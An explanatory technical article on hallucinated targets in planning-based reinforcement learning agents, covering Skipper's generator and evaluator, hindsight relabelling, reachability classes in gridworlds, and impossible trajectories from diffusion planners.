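# Hallucinated subgoals in goal-conditioned reinforcement learning and why they persist out of distribution

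## Agents that propose their own intermediate targets

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. Some agents also plan by using a learned model to propose intermediate targets, such as a doorway on the way across a building, and then trying to reach them. Because the model is learned, it can propose targets that are impossible to reach, such as a position inside a wall or a place to which the agent can no longer return. These are called hallucinated targets, and an agent that accepts one bases its plan on something that cannot happen. Mingde Zhao and colleagues at McGill University and the Mila institute in Montréal have studied the problem most systematically, mainly in small grid-shaped test worlds.

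### A gridworld and its vocabulary

One of these worlds is a 12-by-12 grid. The agent starts at one edge, and the goal is a cell at the opposite edge. Lava fills many of the cells in between, and stepping on lava ends the attempt. At least one safe path always exists.

A *state* is a full description of the situation at one moment, which here means the layout of the floor and the cell the agent occupies. An *action* is a choice open to the agent, in this case a move up, down, left or right. After each action the environment passes to a new state and returns a *reward*, which is 1 on reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. An *episode* is one attempt from start to finish, and a *trajectory* is the record of its states, actions and rewards. The agent acts according to a *policy*, written π, which gives each action a probability in each state.

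The agent tries to maximise the *return*, which is the sum of the rewards still to come, with later rewards counting for less:

G_t = R_{t+1} + γR_{t+2} + γ²R_{t+3} + …

The discount γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, reaching the goal in 17 moves is worth 0.99^16, or about 0.85, while a 40-move detour is worth about 0.68. Without discounting, both routes would be worth 1, so maximizing return would not favor the shorter one.

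The *value function* v_π(s) is the expected return from state s if the agent follows policy π from there on. If the environment and the policy are both deterministic, v_π(s) = r + γv_π(s′), where r is the reward for the next move, γ is the discount factor and s′ is the state that follows. Many agents use this relation to learn, moving their estimate for s towards the reward plus the discounted estimate for s′. This is called bootstrapping because it updates one estimate using another. Its drawback is that a wrong value at one state spreads to the states that lead to it.

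### Why agents split long tasks

An agent that plans move by move on this floor has four choices at every step, which makes about 17 billion possible sequences of 17 moves. Good search methods examine only a small fraction of them, but small errors in a learned model also accumulate with each simulated step. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, 2025) gives this as one reason to plan in longer steps. The agent can pick a few cells along the way, called subgoals, and treat the trip to each as a separate small task.

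To move between intermediate targets, the agent needs a *goal-conditioned policy*, π(a | s, g), which takes the current state s and a goal g as input. The agent uses the same policy to reach each target, including on routes it has not taken before.

Splitting a task into subgoals helps only because this policy is imperfect. Zhao, Alver and colleagues (2023), who introduced a planning agent called Skipper in *Consciousness-Inspired Spatio-Temporal Abstractions for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, concede that if its policy could reach any goal perfectly from any distance, the best plan would be to go straight to the final goal. In practice, distant goals are hard to learn. They compared Skipper with a variant that always aimed directly at the final goal. The variant learned more slowly but caught up later in training, once its policy could cover longer distances. On a floor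 of this size, then, subgoals mainly sped up learning.

### Hindsight relabelling

A goal-conditioned policy needs practice with many goals, but early in training the agent reaches almost none of the goals it attempts. The usual solution is *hindsight relabelling*, which Andrychowicz and colleagues popularized in 2017. This method treats past experience as if some state chosen afterwards had been the goal.

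Suppose the agent sets out for a goal cell G and passes through cells A, B, C, D, E and F before time runs out. The trajectory fails to reach G, but it contains a working route from A to F, so it is a success if F is the goal. The procedure therefore reuses a single step, such as the one from C to D, with a new goal. If the new goal is D, the step shows that D is one move from C, and if the new goal is F, it shows that the trip from C takes one move more than the trip from D. A failed episode can supply many such training examples. Skipper draws four random states from each trajectory it stores and uses them as additional goals.

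Where the new goal comes from matters a great deal. *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning* (Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues, 2025) describes two common rules for choosing it. For a step at time t, FUTURE uses the state at a later time t′ > t in the same episode, so the step from C to D can receive D, E or F as its goal. EPISODE uses the state at any time 0 ≤ t′ ≤ T, where T is the time at which the episode ends, so A, B and C are also possible.

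Under FUTURE, every goal in the training data is one that the agent later reached, so a network trained only on these pairs gets no examples of goals that the agent has passed and can't return to. Suppose a door between B and C locks once the agent has gone through. The agent can no longer reach A from C, and only EPISODE can pair state C with goal A. Both rules draw the state and the goal from the same episode, so neither can pair C with a cell that the agent visited only in other episodes, or with a "state" that doesn't exist in the environment.

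### Generator, evaluator and policy

An agent like Skipper has three learned parts. The *generator* proposes targets, which are states or sets of states that the agent uses in planning. The *evaluator* estimates whether, and how soon, the agent can reach a given target from a given state. The low-level policy, which is the goal-conditioned policy of the previous paragraphs, chooses the agent's actions.

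At the start of an episode, Skipper's generator produces 32 candidate states, which Zhao and colleagues call checkpoints. A clustering step cuts these to 12, spread over the floor, and always keeps the final goal among them. The evaluator then estimates how many moves each trip between two checkpoints would take and how much reward it would bring. The agent deletes every link estimated to take more than 8 moves, and a standard algorithm finds the best route through the remaining graph of a dozen or so points. The policy steers the agent toward the first checkpoint on that route, and the agent chooses its next checkpoint when it arrives or after 8 moves.

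By design, the generator only proposes states that might occur in the current episode, and the evaluator alone judges whether the agent can reach them. The route-finding algorithm uses only the evaluator's estimates. If one of these is badly wrong, no later stage of planning catches the error.

Skipper uses its model at *decision time*, meaning when it chooses what to do next. LEAP, an earlier agent, also does this. It searches for a chain of subgoals leading to the final goal, then heads for the first one. MuZero, which plays board games and video games, plans similarly but on a finer scale, searching a tree of predicted future states before each move.

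*Background planning* uses the model as a source of extra training data instead. The classic example is Dyna, which Richard Sutton proposed in 1991. Dyna's model takes a state from past experience, supplies an action and predicts the next state. The agent then updates its value estimates on this imagined step as it would on a real one. When it acts, the agent follows what it has learned. The predicted state is a target in the sense used here but not a subgoal, because the agent never tries to reach it.

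Zhao and colleagues group all these designs under "target-assisted planning". The category is broad enough to include both one-step predictions in Dyna and distant checkpoints in Skipper, but all of these designs can treat an unreachable target as reachable. Dyna and MuZero treat every state the model generates as reachable. Skipper and LEAP do estimate distances, but their estimates for generated targets can be far off. A bad target in decision-time planning misdirects the agent's actions in the current episode, while one in background planning corrupts the value estimates, and bootstrapping then spreads the error to other states.

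A decision-time planner can work out a route on a floor it has never seen. Dyna's imagined steps typically start from states it visited in training, and they don't let it adjust its behavior as it acts.

### What counts as unfamiliar

"Out of distribution" means that the agent faces situations that differ systematically from those in its training. In the main experiments, the agents train on 50 fixed floor layouts in which each cell of the field has a 40% chance of containing lava. The researchers then test them on new random layouts with lava probabilities of 25%, 35%, 45% and 55%. Moves have the same effects, lava still ends the episode and reaching the goal still gives a reward of 1, but the floor is arranged differently, so the route to the goal changes.

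This is enough to make memorisation fail. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, a model-free agent came close to Skipper on new layouts only when it had trained on a different layout in every episode. The shift is otherwise mild, because the four test densities average to the training density and two of the four floors are easier than those the agents trained on.

The tests do not cover new rules, such as making lava harmless, or new kinds of scene. Zhao and colleagues cite the move from simulated to physical robots as a motive for the research, but they did not test it. Their agents see the whole floor from above, which keeps perception easy. The world is deliberately small and simple so that researchers can compute the true distance between any two states and know for certain whether a target was reachable. In most richer environments, nobody has that information.

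### Hallucination and delusion

Zhao traces the problem back to work on errors in learned models of the environment. In 2014 Talvitie identified a mismatch between training and planning: agents learn from states they have experienced, but plan with states their models have made up. In 2017 Talvitie tried to train models to correct themselves after an error. Jafferjee and colleagues used the word "hallucinating" in the title of a 2020 paper on Dyna-style planning. They suspected that value estimates for made-up states were misleading agents, and they showed that learning improved when an oracle, a checker with access to the truth, rejected updates that relied on such states. Zhao also recalls a conference talk in which David Silver said his AlphaGo team had struggled with "delusions" in shogi and had dealt with them by trial and error.

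The Skipper paper reports this problem in its own agent. In one run, the generator proposed a checkpoint that did not exist, and the evaluator placed it very close to every other state. The planner therefore used it as a shortcut, and a goal at least 17 moves away appeared to be 2.2 moves away. The paper's remedy, "delusion suppression", was an optional addition to training that presented generated checkpoints to the evaluator alongside states from real experience. It was off by default and was described in an appendix. At this stage, "delusional" described the checkpoint itself, so one word covered both the generator's mistake and the evaluator's.

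Zhao and colleagues distinguished hallucination from delusion in 2025, after Zhao noticed that the behaviour was common to many existing planning agents. They drew on a psychiatric model in which one system in the brain forms beliefs and another tests them and rejects the false ones. A *hallucination* is the generator's error of producing a target that the agent cannot reach, either because no such state exists or because the path to it is closed. A *delusion* is the agent's failure to reject that target. In the run just described, the non-existent checkpoint was the hallucination, and the estimate that placed it next to everything else was the delusion. A plan that depends on reaching such a target is called delusional.

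The psychiatric terms are labels for two kinds of numerical error. The argument depends on separating the two, but not on their resemblance to human illness. When the evaluator rejects a hallucinated target, the agent wastes only the computation spent on proposing and checking it, so a designer can protect an agent from its generator's mistakes without preventing them.

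## What makes a target unreachable

A target is hallucinated if the agent cannot reach it, but "cannot" covers several situations. Lava may surround the target, a door may have locked behind the agent, the target may be twenty moves away when the agent has only eight, or the agent's policy may be too poor to get there. Zhao and colleagues count only the first two as hallucinations, though the quantity their evaluator learns depends on all four.

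### The time of first arrival

Suppose an agent starts in state s and follows policy π, with g as its target. Let D_π(s, g) be the number of moves until the agent is first in g, or ∞ if it never gets there. D is a random variable, because the policy may choose actions at random and the environment may respond at random. The *feasibility* of g within τ steps is the probability that the agent arrives in time:

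p(D ≤ τ) = p(D = 1) + p(D = 2) + … + p(D = τ)

Suppose the target is two cells to the right, and on each move the agent goes right with probability 0.9 and otherwise bumps into a wall and stays put. It cannot reach the target in one move. It arrives in exactly two moves with probability 0.9² = 0.81, and in exactly three with probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.162. Feasibility is therefore 0 within one move, 0.81 within two and 0.972 within three.

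Zhao and colleagues call a target feasible if this probability is above zero, however small. An agent that moves at random has about one chance in four billion of following a particular 16-move route, but the cell at the end still counts as feasible within 16 steps. In practice the cutoff is higher. Their version of Dyna, for example, discards an imagined next state if the estimated probability of reaching it in one move is under 5%.

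Naderian, Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues (2020) had already defined nearly the same quantity in *C-Learning*, with the agent's first action held fixed. They also explain why it is better to count arrivals within h steps than in exactly h. An agent that moves one square at a time on a checkerboard can get from a dark square to a light one only in an odd number of moves, so the probability of arriving in exactly h moves jumps up and down as h grows, which makes it hard for a network to learn.

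Many agents instead store a single number, the expected value of γ^D, where γ is the discount. If the agent never arrives, D is infinite and γ^D is zero, so an unreachable target should score zero. But this number combines how likely the agent is to arrive with how long it takes. With γ = 0.99, a target that the agent is certain to reach in 16 moves scores 0.85, and so does one that it reaches in a single move 86% of the time and otherwise never reaches. Yang, Mustafin and colleagues (2026) prove in *SUN* that an agent can reach a target with score V within n moves with probability at least V − γ^(n+1). For a score of 0.85, this guarantees only a 25% chance of arriving within 50 moves. Zhao and colleagues' evaluator estimates the distribution of D, which separates the probability of arriving from the time it takes.

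### Three classes of target

Zhao and colleagues sort single-state targets into three classes, which they label G.0, G.1 and G.2. The classes set no limit on time:

- A *reachable target* (G.0) is a state that some policy has a chance of reaching from s, however long the trip takes.
- A *permanently unreachable target* (G.1) is a "state" that does not exist in the environment, so no policy reaches it from anywhere.
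- A *currently unreachable target* (G.2) is a real state of the environment, but no policy reaches it from s.

A cell twenty moves away is a reachable target even for an agent that allows itself eight moves to reach each subgoal. It is a poor next subgoal, but not a hallucinated one.

A permanently unreachable target can look normal. One of Zhao and colleagues' examples is a picture of the floor with no agent on it, but another shows the agent standing on a free cell surrounded by lava. That target is unreachable only because every route to the cell crosses lava, and stepping on lava ends the episode.

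Inspecting a target can't show whether it is currently unreachable, because the same state may be reachable from somewhere else. Yang and colleagues give the example of an agent that starts each episode in one of two unconnected rooms, less often in the second. All the tiles are real, and the agent may have visited every one of them in earlier episodes. But if it starts in the first room and always picks the tile it has visited least as its target, it will choose one in the second room, which it can't reach.

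Zhao and colleagues call such targets "temporarily infeasible", but they stay out of reach for the rest of the episode. If the agent could get from s to some other state and from there to the target, the target would already be reachable from s. Only a new episode with a different start can make it reachable. Within an episode, a single irreversible move can also put many reachable targets out of reach.

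Papers in this literature define "reachable" differently. Yang and colleagues require that some policy reach the goal in bounded expected time. If the only way to a cell is over a bridge that collapses half the time and strands the agent, the cell is still reachable under Zhao and colleagues' definition, because the agent has a chance of getting there. It doesn't meet Yang and colleagues' requirement, because the agent never arrives in half of all attempts and the expected time is therefore infinite.

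### The SwordShieldMonster gridworld

On the lava floor described earlier, which Zhao and colleagues call RandDistShift, the agent can walk between any two states that do not end the episode, so currently unreachable targets never occur. To study such targets, the researchers built a second gridworld, SwordShieldMonster.

It has the same lava and the same four moves, plus a sword, a shield and a monster guarding a treasure. The agent picks up an item by stepping onto its cell and cannot drop it. If the agent reaches the monster with both items, it gets the reward. If it arrives without one of them, the episode ends without a reward. Every floor has safe paths to the sword, the shield and the monster.

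A state now includes what the agent is carrying. Zhao and colleagues write this as a pair, ⟨sword, shield⟩, with 1 for an item the agent has and 0 for one it lacks. The four possession classes are ⟨0,0⟩, ⟨1,0⟩, ⟨0,1⟩ and ⟨1,1⟩. Each class contains its own copy of the floor, so there are about four times as many states as in RandDistShift.

Ignoring lava, the agent can get from one class to another as long as it doesn't have to give anything up:

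| Agent now has | Target ⟨0,0⟩ | Target ⟨1,0⟩ | Target ⟨0,1⟩ | Target ⟨1,1⟩ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither, ⟨0,0⟩ | possible | possible | possible | possible |
| Sword, ⟨1,0⟩ | impossible | possible | impossible | possible |
| Shield, ⟨0,1⟩ | impossible | impossible | possible | possible |
| Both, ⟨1,1⟩ | impossible | impossible | impossible | possible |

Nine of the 16 pairs are possible. (Zhao lists only four transitions between classes, leaving out staying in the same class and picking up both items in turn.) Counting one item at a time gives the same result. The only impossible combination is to have the item now and lack it in the target, so three of four combinations are possible for each item, and 3 × 3 = 9 for both. The possible share shrinks quickly as items are added. With ten items that the agent could never drop, only (3/4)^10, or about 6%, of the pairs would be possible.

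If a generator ignored what the agent is carrying and proposed real states from the four classes equally often, 7 in 16 of its proposals, or 44%, would be unreachable, assuming the agent is also equally likely to be in any class. The share would be zero for an agent with neither item, half for an agent with one and three quarters for an agent with both. In the test episodes the agent starts with neither, so such a generator would get worse as the agent got closer to winning. The generator in the actual experiments was trained on states that came later in the same episode, and only around 5% of its proposals were unreachable.

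Lava can make additional targets unreachable. If the sword lies in the only gap in a line of lava, the agent has to pick it up to get through. An agent on the near side then can't reach any state in which it is on the far side without the sword, even if it has picked up nothing yet.

### Targets that stand for sets of states

Many agents have a set of states as their target, such as all the states near a doorway, and reach it by entering any one of them. Continuous environments often require this because the probability of hitting one exact state is often zero. Naderian and colleagues point this out and treat a goal as achieved once the agent comes within a small radius of it. For a simulated car, they check only the location, so a single goal covers every direction the car might be facing.

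A set can contain states from all three classes. Zhao and colleagues state a theorem about this case. Let g₋ be the target g with all its unreachable members removed, whether permanently or currently unreachable. Then for every policy π,

p(D_π(s, g) ≤ τ) = p(D_π(s, g₋) ≤ τ)

They do not give a proof, but the result follows from the definition of D as the time at which the agent first enters any member of the set. Starting from s, the agent has no chance of entering an unreachable member, so any first arrival is in a reachable one, and removing the unreachable members leaves D unchanged. A set is therefore unreachable only if all its members are.

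The generator usually outputs a target as an embedding, a list of numbers, and there may be no record of which states it stands for. Any target might include impossible states. Zhao calls this problem benign because such states do not make a target more feasible.

The theorem's argument works on a grid, where states can be counted, but not in a continuous space, where an agent can be certain to enter a region and still have zero probability of hitting any particular point in it. Removing every "unreachable" point would then remove the whole target. The theorem also compares g and g₋ under the same behaviour, but impossible members can still affect how a goal-conditioned policy acts if they change the embedding it receives.

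A more serious gap concerns what the target is worth. Zhao and colleagues define the value of a target as

U = r + E[γ^min(D, τ) · V(s_end)]

Here r is the expected discounted reward along the way, and s_end is the agent's state when it arrives or runs out of time. That state is never an unreachable member of the target, so the definition is sound. But a planner has to estimate the value before the agent sets out, and it may base that estimate on the target alone.

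Suppose a target contains two cells. Cell X is real, the agent is sure to reach it, and its value is 0.5. Cell Y is next to the goal but sealed off by lava, and the learned value function assigns it 0.99. The target's feasibility is 1, so the evaluator is right to accept it. A planner that averages the two values will estimate the target's value at about 0.75, and one that uses the higher value will estimate it at 0.99, but the agent will end up in X, which is worth 0.5. An evaluator that rejects only unreachable targets can't detect this error, so the theorem determines whether to reject a set but not how to value it.

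For sets with at least one reachable member, Zhao and colleagues list only the opposite risk, that the evaluator might wrongly judge the target unreachable. Their experiments on sets do not test valuation either. They expanded each target to include neighbouring cells, up to five cells in total, and measured how accurately the evaluator estimated feasibility while the agent moved at random. These targets never combined reachable states with currently unreachable ones. Every target in the main planning experiments is a single state, so the problem does not arise.

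### Reachable by some policy, or by this one

A target's class depends on the environment and the agent's current state, but not on the agent's skill, because a target is reachable if any policy could get there. Feasibility within τ steps depends on the specific policy, and the evaluator learns it for the agent's current one.

If a barely trained agent always moves right, a target two cells to its left is reachable, because a different policy would get there in two moves, but its feasibility under the agent's current policy is zero. An evaluator that rejects the target for this policy is correct, even though the target is not a hallucination. The target may become feasible with more training, so the evaluator's estimates have to change with the policy.

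No policy can reach a hallucinated target, including the agent's own, so a high feasibility estimate for one is always wrong. A low estimate for a reachable target may be a mistake, or it may correctly reflect a weak policy. Zhao and colleagues therefore check the evaluator against true distances computed for the agent's current policy rather than against the shortest possible routes.

Naderian and colleagues write C^π for the probability of reaching a goal in time under a given policy, and C* for the probability under the best possible policy. Their agent learns to estimate C*, which should be zero for any goal that no policy can reach in time. They note that the policy alone doesn't indicate when a goal is unreachable, because it still returns an action.

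In hierarchical agents, where a high-level policy sets subgoals for a low-level one, the practical concern is usually what the low-level policy can do. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists subgoals that the low-level policy can't achieve as a known difficulty of this design. *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example in which the high-level policy learns to choose subgoals in safe areas but behind obstacles, and the low-level policy can't manage the long way round. Zhao and colleagues would class such a subgoal as reachable if a way round exists. The method in *Strict Subgoal Execution* (2025) identifies the set of unreliable subgoals from the agent's failures and partial successes, so the set can change as the agent improves.

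An agent choosing its next subgoal needs one it can reach with its current policy, since it can't follow a route that only a better agent could. During training, targets that only a better policy could reach also matter, because an agent that rejects every target it can't yet reach gets no practice at reaching them. If an agent has missed a subgoal a hundred times, it can't tell from those failures alone whether the subgoal is impossible or just difficult.

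## How learned generators come to propose unreachable targets

Most generators learn from states that an agent has visited. These examples show what a state looks like but not which other states lead to it, so a generator can propose targets that the agent wastes attempts trying to reach. In Skipper, for example, the ability that makes the generator useful on new floors also makes it propose impossible states.

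### Skipper's generator

Zhao and colleagues designed the generator to treat each state as two parts. The *context* is whatever stays the same throughout an episode, such as the floor layout. The *partial description* is whatever distinguishes states within the episode, such as the agent's position. One network, the splitter, extracts both parts from a state, and another, the fuser, combines a context and a partial description into a full state.

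Hindsight relabelling supplies training pairs made up of a source state s and a target state g from the same episode. The splitter takes the context c from s and the description z from g, and the fuser has to reconstruct g from the two. Because c comes from a different moment, it doesn't contain the agent's position in g, so z has to supply it. But z has only six binary digits, too few to hold a floor plan, so the layout has to come from c. The networks thus learn the division without labels, but they need varied layouts to do so. When Zhao and colleagues trained Skipper on a single layout, the split failed and the agent performed poorly even in training.

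This design is a conditional variational autoencoder, a standard kind of generative model. Training raises a lower bound on the log-probability of the real target given the context:

log p(g | c) ≥ E[log p(g | c, z)] − KL(q(z | g) ‖ p(z | c))

The first term measures how well the fuser reconstructs g, which in Skipper means placing the agent in the right cell. The second is a penalty that grows as q, the distribution of descriptions extracted from real states, differs more from p, the distribution the model samples from when it generates. In Skipper this penalty has a weight of only 0.00025.

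To generate a checkpoint, Skipper takes the context from the current state, draws a new description at random and combines the two. Each description consists of six binary digits, so the generator can produce at most 64 different checkpoints for one floor. The grid has 144 cells, so the digits can't simply be coordinates, and the cell a description stands for depends on the layout.

This procedure does not involve routes, because Zhao and colleagues deliberately left reachability to the evaluator. This division makes sense because the length of a trip changes as the agent's policy improves, while the link between layouts, positions and states stays the same and carries over to new floors.

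The generator can even propose a lava cell as a checkpoint. The agent can step onto lava, so this target is not hallucinated, but reaching it ends the episode. Zhao and colleagues point out that simply swapping the two states in each training pair would fix this. The generator would then reconstruct only states in which the agent went on to act, and these are never lava cells.

### Recombining real parts into impossible states

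The random draw makes the generator useful on a new floor. Even if the agent has never stood in a particular gap between two patches of lava, the generator can combine the new layout with a description it learned elsewhere and propose the gap as a checkpoint. Director, another hierarchical agent, generates goals along the path it is already following. Zhao and colleagues argue that Skipper's wider range of proposals is an advantage in new situations.

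The same operation produces impossible states. Suppose, to simplify, that one description stands for "row 3, column 7". On several training floors, the agent could walk to that cell. On the present floor, the cell is free but surrounded by lava. The fuser combines a real layout with a position the agent has occupied before, and the result is a target the agent can never reach.

To leave this target out, the generator would have to search the whole floor for a safe path to the cell. The cell's immediate surroundings may not show that it is unreachable, because a thin line of lava can cut off a large region that otherwise looks normal. Training doesn't teach the generator to detect this either. No trajectory on the present floor passes through the cell, so no training pair combines this layout with this description, and training never corrects the fuser's output for the combination.

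In the formula above, a learned p(z | c) could give a low probability to descriptions that don't fit the layout, but Skipper draws its descriptions at random. Zhao and colleagues call this a major shortcoming, although mainly because many of the resulting checkpoints are unimportant.

Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that around 3% of the candidates proposed by a revised version of the generator in SwordShieldMonster were permanently unreachable. They tracked this share during training, so it isn't a separate measurement on unfamiliar floors.

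Recombination causes far more problems in planners that build a long path out of short ones. CompDiffuser generates overlapping segments of a path and fuses them into a single plan. *Marginal-Preserving Coupled Diffusion Composition for Long-Horizon Planning* (2026) reports a test of 500 such plans in a large maze, each the planner's first choice from a batch of 40. Before fusion, 73.4% of the plans had no segments that crossed a wall, but only 51.2% were free of crossings afterwards. Joining valid segments produced an invalid plan 31% of the time in this maze and 27.5% of the time in a maze with a simulated four-legged robot. The test checked only the centre line of each path, so it ignored the width of the robot's body.

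The joins are a likely place for errors, because neighbouring segments may follow different routes. *Refining Compositional Diffusion for Reliable Long-Horizon Planning* (2026) supports this with 100 CompDiffuser plans from the four-legged robot's maze. When a plan that hit a wall was compared with one that didn't, the overlapping segments disagreed more in the colliding plan 92% of the time. However, two segments can match at the join and still form an impossible path. Generators can also fail by interpolating between separate groups of valid outputs, as *Action Hallucination in Generative Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) illustrates with robot actions.

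### Training pairs that include unreachable targets

A generator can also propose currently unreachable targets because it correctly reproduces training data that contain them. For example, an agent might spend a third of a SwordShieldMonster episode with neither item, a third with only the sword and a third with both. The EPISODE rule ignores the order of the two states it pairs, so in a third of the pairs the agent holds an item in the source state that it lacks in the target. Each of these pairs trains the generator to propose a state the agent can't return to.

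The FUTURE rule avoids this by using only later states as targets. A third rule, PERTASK, pairs the source with states from any episode on the same floor, so its targets include states that the agent reached only from a different starting point or after picking up the items in a different order.

Zhao reports that the original Skipper used EPISODE. This did not create currently unreachable targets on the lava floor, since the agent can always walk back. In SwordShieldMonster, around 5% of the candidates were currently unreachable with FUTURE pairs, and EPISODE and PERTASK both produced significantly more. Zhao and colleagues therefore trained the generator with FUTURE in all their other experiments. The evaluator, however, needs the pairs that FUTURE leaves out.

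No choice of pairs reduced the rate to zero. FUTURE contains no bad pairs, so the 5% that remained under it can't come from them, and Zhao and colleagues don't explain the remainder. Recombination is a likely cause. If the context indicates that the agent has the sword and the random description comes from a state without it, the fuser receives a combination that never occurs in FUTURE's training pairs, and it may well output a state without the sword.

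These rates are low for a single target, but a plan involves many targets. In SwordShieldMonster, Skipper keeps 24 checkpoints after pruning. If each has an 8% chance of being unreachable, the graph contains about two unreachable checkpoints on average. If the errors are also independent, about six graphs in seven contain at least one.

Zhao and colleagues expect that in some environments FUTURE may not train a generator to propose distant targets. They suggest mixing in PERTASK pairs in those environments, at the risk that the generator will propose more targets that are currently unreachable.

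Newer subgoal generators also train on later states from the same recording. *SAGE* (2026) presents one that predicts what the agent should observe a given number of steps from now on its way to a final goal, such as a view from the correct side of an object it has to push. The training target is the observation recorded at that later step, so it was always reachable from the source. During planning, however, the agent's recent history and goal may never have appeared in the same recording. The generator then has to produce a subgoal for a new combination, and the training pairs don't guarantee that this subgoal is reachable.

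### Errors that build up over imagined steps

Skipper and SAGE predict a distant state directly. Many other agents use a model that predicts only the next state, then feed each prediction back into the model to get the one after it. Dreamer, a background-planning agent, generates whole trajectories this way.

Suppose the model's prediction is off by a distance e at each step, and the environment multiplies any existing error by a factor L. After H steps the total error can reach

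e + eL + eL² + … + eL^(H−1) = e(L^H − 1)/(L − 1)

If e is 1% of a cell's width and L = 1.1, the error after 20 steps can reach 57% of a cell's width, which is enough to move an agent from the middle of a corridor into the wall. If errors didn't grow (L = 1), the total would be at most 20%. The calculation assumes that e stays constant, but e may rise because the model was trained on real states and now receives its own flawed predictions as input.

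A model can jump from one real state to another that the agent could reach only by a long detour, then continue correctly from there. In their adaptation of DreamerV2, Zhao and colleagues distinguish such a jump from errors that make later states unreachable. One test asks whether each imagined state could follow from the one before, and another asks whether the agent could ever reach it from the real state where the imagined trajectory began. The second is meant to catch accumulated errors. They lacked the computing power to obtain full results, so they give no rate for this source of hallucination. Their main background-planning experiments used Dyna, which imagines only single steps, so errors can't accumulate.

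### Guidance in diffusion planners

Diffusion planners avoid this chain of predictions by generating all the steps of a trajectory together. The best known is Diffuser, which Janner and colleagues introduced in 2022. It starts from random numbers and removes noise in many small steps until a trajectory remains. In one large maze, a plan has 256 time steps, each with four numbers for the state and two for the action, or 1,536 numbers in all. Most lists of 1,536 numbers don't describe a possible movement. The realistic ones occupy a thin region, called the data manifold, in the space of all such lists.

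A planner wants a good trajectory as well as a realistic one. Diffuser therefore has a second network that predicts the return J of a trajectory x. At each denoising step, the planner shifts x slightly in the direction that raises the prediction. This is called guidance, and its aim is to draw samples from

p̃(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(J(x))

If the model's p(x) is zero for every impossible trajectory, the guided distribution p̃(x) is zero for those trajectories too, however high their predicted return, so perfect guidance of a perfect model would never produce an impossible plan.

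*Local Manifold Approximation and Projection for Manifold-Aware Diffusion Planning* (Lee and Choi, 2025) explains why the guidance is inexact. Partway through denoising, the planner has only a noisy trajectory x_i, which could still turn into many different clean ones. The correct guide is log E[exp(J) | x_i], but a network trained in the usual way to minimise squared error learns E[J | x_i].

Suppose x_i will become a plan with a return of 4 with probability q, and otherwise one with a return of 0. The learned guide is 4q, whose slope in q is always 4. The correct guide is log(1 − q + q·e⁴), whose slope is about 14.6 at q = 0.05 and 1.1 at q = 0.9. The learned guide therefore pushes too weakly when the good plan is unlikely and almost four times too hard when it is likely. Pushing too hard can move the trajectory off the data manifold, for instance by straightening a path around a wall until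 it cuts through the wall.

Lee and Choi also state that the gap between the correct and learned pushes can grow with √d, where d is the number of values in the plan. This would make long plans especially vulnerable, but their proof doesn't establish such growth in general. It expresses the gap as the average of a single error term multiplied by d independent noise variables. That average is at most the root-mean-square size of the error term, times a factor that doesn't depend on d. The gap can therefore keep growing with d only if the error term grows too, which is plausible when rewards add up over many steps but isn't shown in the proof.

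Designers can weaken the guidance, but then it affects the plan less. *Tree-Guided Diffusion Planner* (2025) describes this as a trade-off between following the guide and keeping the trajectory realistic. It also reports that planners trained on paths with a fixed start and end often produce poor or impossible routes when a user adds an intermediate goal.

Guidance towards safety carries the same risk. According to *Graph-Guided Safe Diffuser* (2026), a strong push away from hazards can produce trajectories that satisfy the safety constraints at each point but are physically impossible for the robot. A trajectory that leaves the data manifold can still be feasible, though, because the recorded demonstrations cover only some of the movements a robot can make.

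Some newer planners don't use a separate network to predict returns. *Diffusion Subgoal Planning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains one model to generate subgoals with the final goal as an input and another to generate them without it. In the standard form of this technique, the planner amplifies the difference between the two models' denoising directions. This avoids the return network's errors, but amplifying the difference by more than a factor of one pushes samples beyond what either model learned, so they can still end up off the data manifold.

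### How often diffusion plans are impossible

Lee and Choi tested the unmodified Diffuser in a large two-dimensional maze. They picked random pairs of start and goal positions, generated 10, 20 or 30 plans for each pair, and used a checker with access to the maze to find plans that passed through walls. At least one plan crossed a wall for 50% of the pairs with 10 plans each, 62% with 20 and 66% with 30.

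The caption of a related graph describes these percentages as shares of all trajectories, which conflicts with the main text. The main text's definition fits better, because drawing more trajectories shouldn't raise the share that are bad. By that definition, between 5% and 50% of individual plans cross a wall. If all pairs were equally difficult, the first result would imply a rate of about 7% per plan, and the other two figures would be about 75% and 88%. The real figures rise much more slowly, so the crossings must be concentrated in certain pairs.

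The experiment doesn't show how many of the crossings guidance caused. The planner received only a start and a goal, and Lee and Choi did not compare guided with unguided runs. Guidance can't be the only cause, because the 100 CompDiffuser plans mentioned earlier were unguided and some of those also hit walls. More direct evidence comes from a test in which Lee and Choi guided Diffuser towards rarely used routes. Diffuser then found more of the possible paths but also produced more impossible ones. They show this in pictures but don't report rates.

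These percentages aren't comparable with Skipper's 3% and 5%, which are for single states. A plan fails if any of its steps does, so a 0.3% chance of error at each of 256 independent steps would ruin more than half of all plans. A plan that crosses a wall also needn't contain a hallucinated target in the strict sense, because the points on both sides may be real and reachable but more than one step apart. Hierarchical Diffuser, which generates subgoals 15 steps apart, is closer to Skipper. Lee and Choi's pictures show that its subgoals often lead through walls, but again they give no rate.

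Tasks with simulated robots that run or hop have no walls to check plans against, so Lee and Choi measured the squared distance between each planned next state and the one the simulator would produce. For all three robots, this error was about twice as large when Diffuser had trained on everything an agent did while learning as when it had trained only on the less varied data from the partly trained agent that resulted.

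*GeoSDF-Diff* (2026) reports that two existing planners, MPD-Bspline and PRESTO, found collision-free trajectories in only 39.8% and 36.7% of cases on average when tested on cluttered maps they had not trained on. These are the highest failure rates among the measurements here, but the unfamiliar maps may account for part of them.

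## How planning turns an unreachable target into bad behaviour

Proposing an unreachable target does no harm until the planner assigns it a high value. The agent then acts on it, which causes the bad behaviour.

### The value of a target the agent never reaches

By the definition that Zhao and colleagues use, the value of a single trip towards a target is

U = r + γ^min(D, τ) · V(s_end)

U is the reward on the way plus the discounted value of s_end, the state the agent is in when it arrives (after D moves) or runs out of time (after τ). A planner has to estimate U before the trip, so it usually fills in an estimated distance and the target's value. For an unreachable target, both numbers are for an arrival that won't happen.

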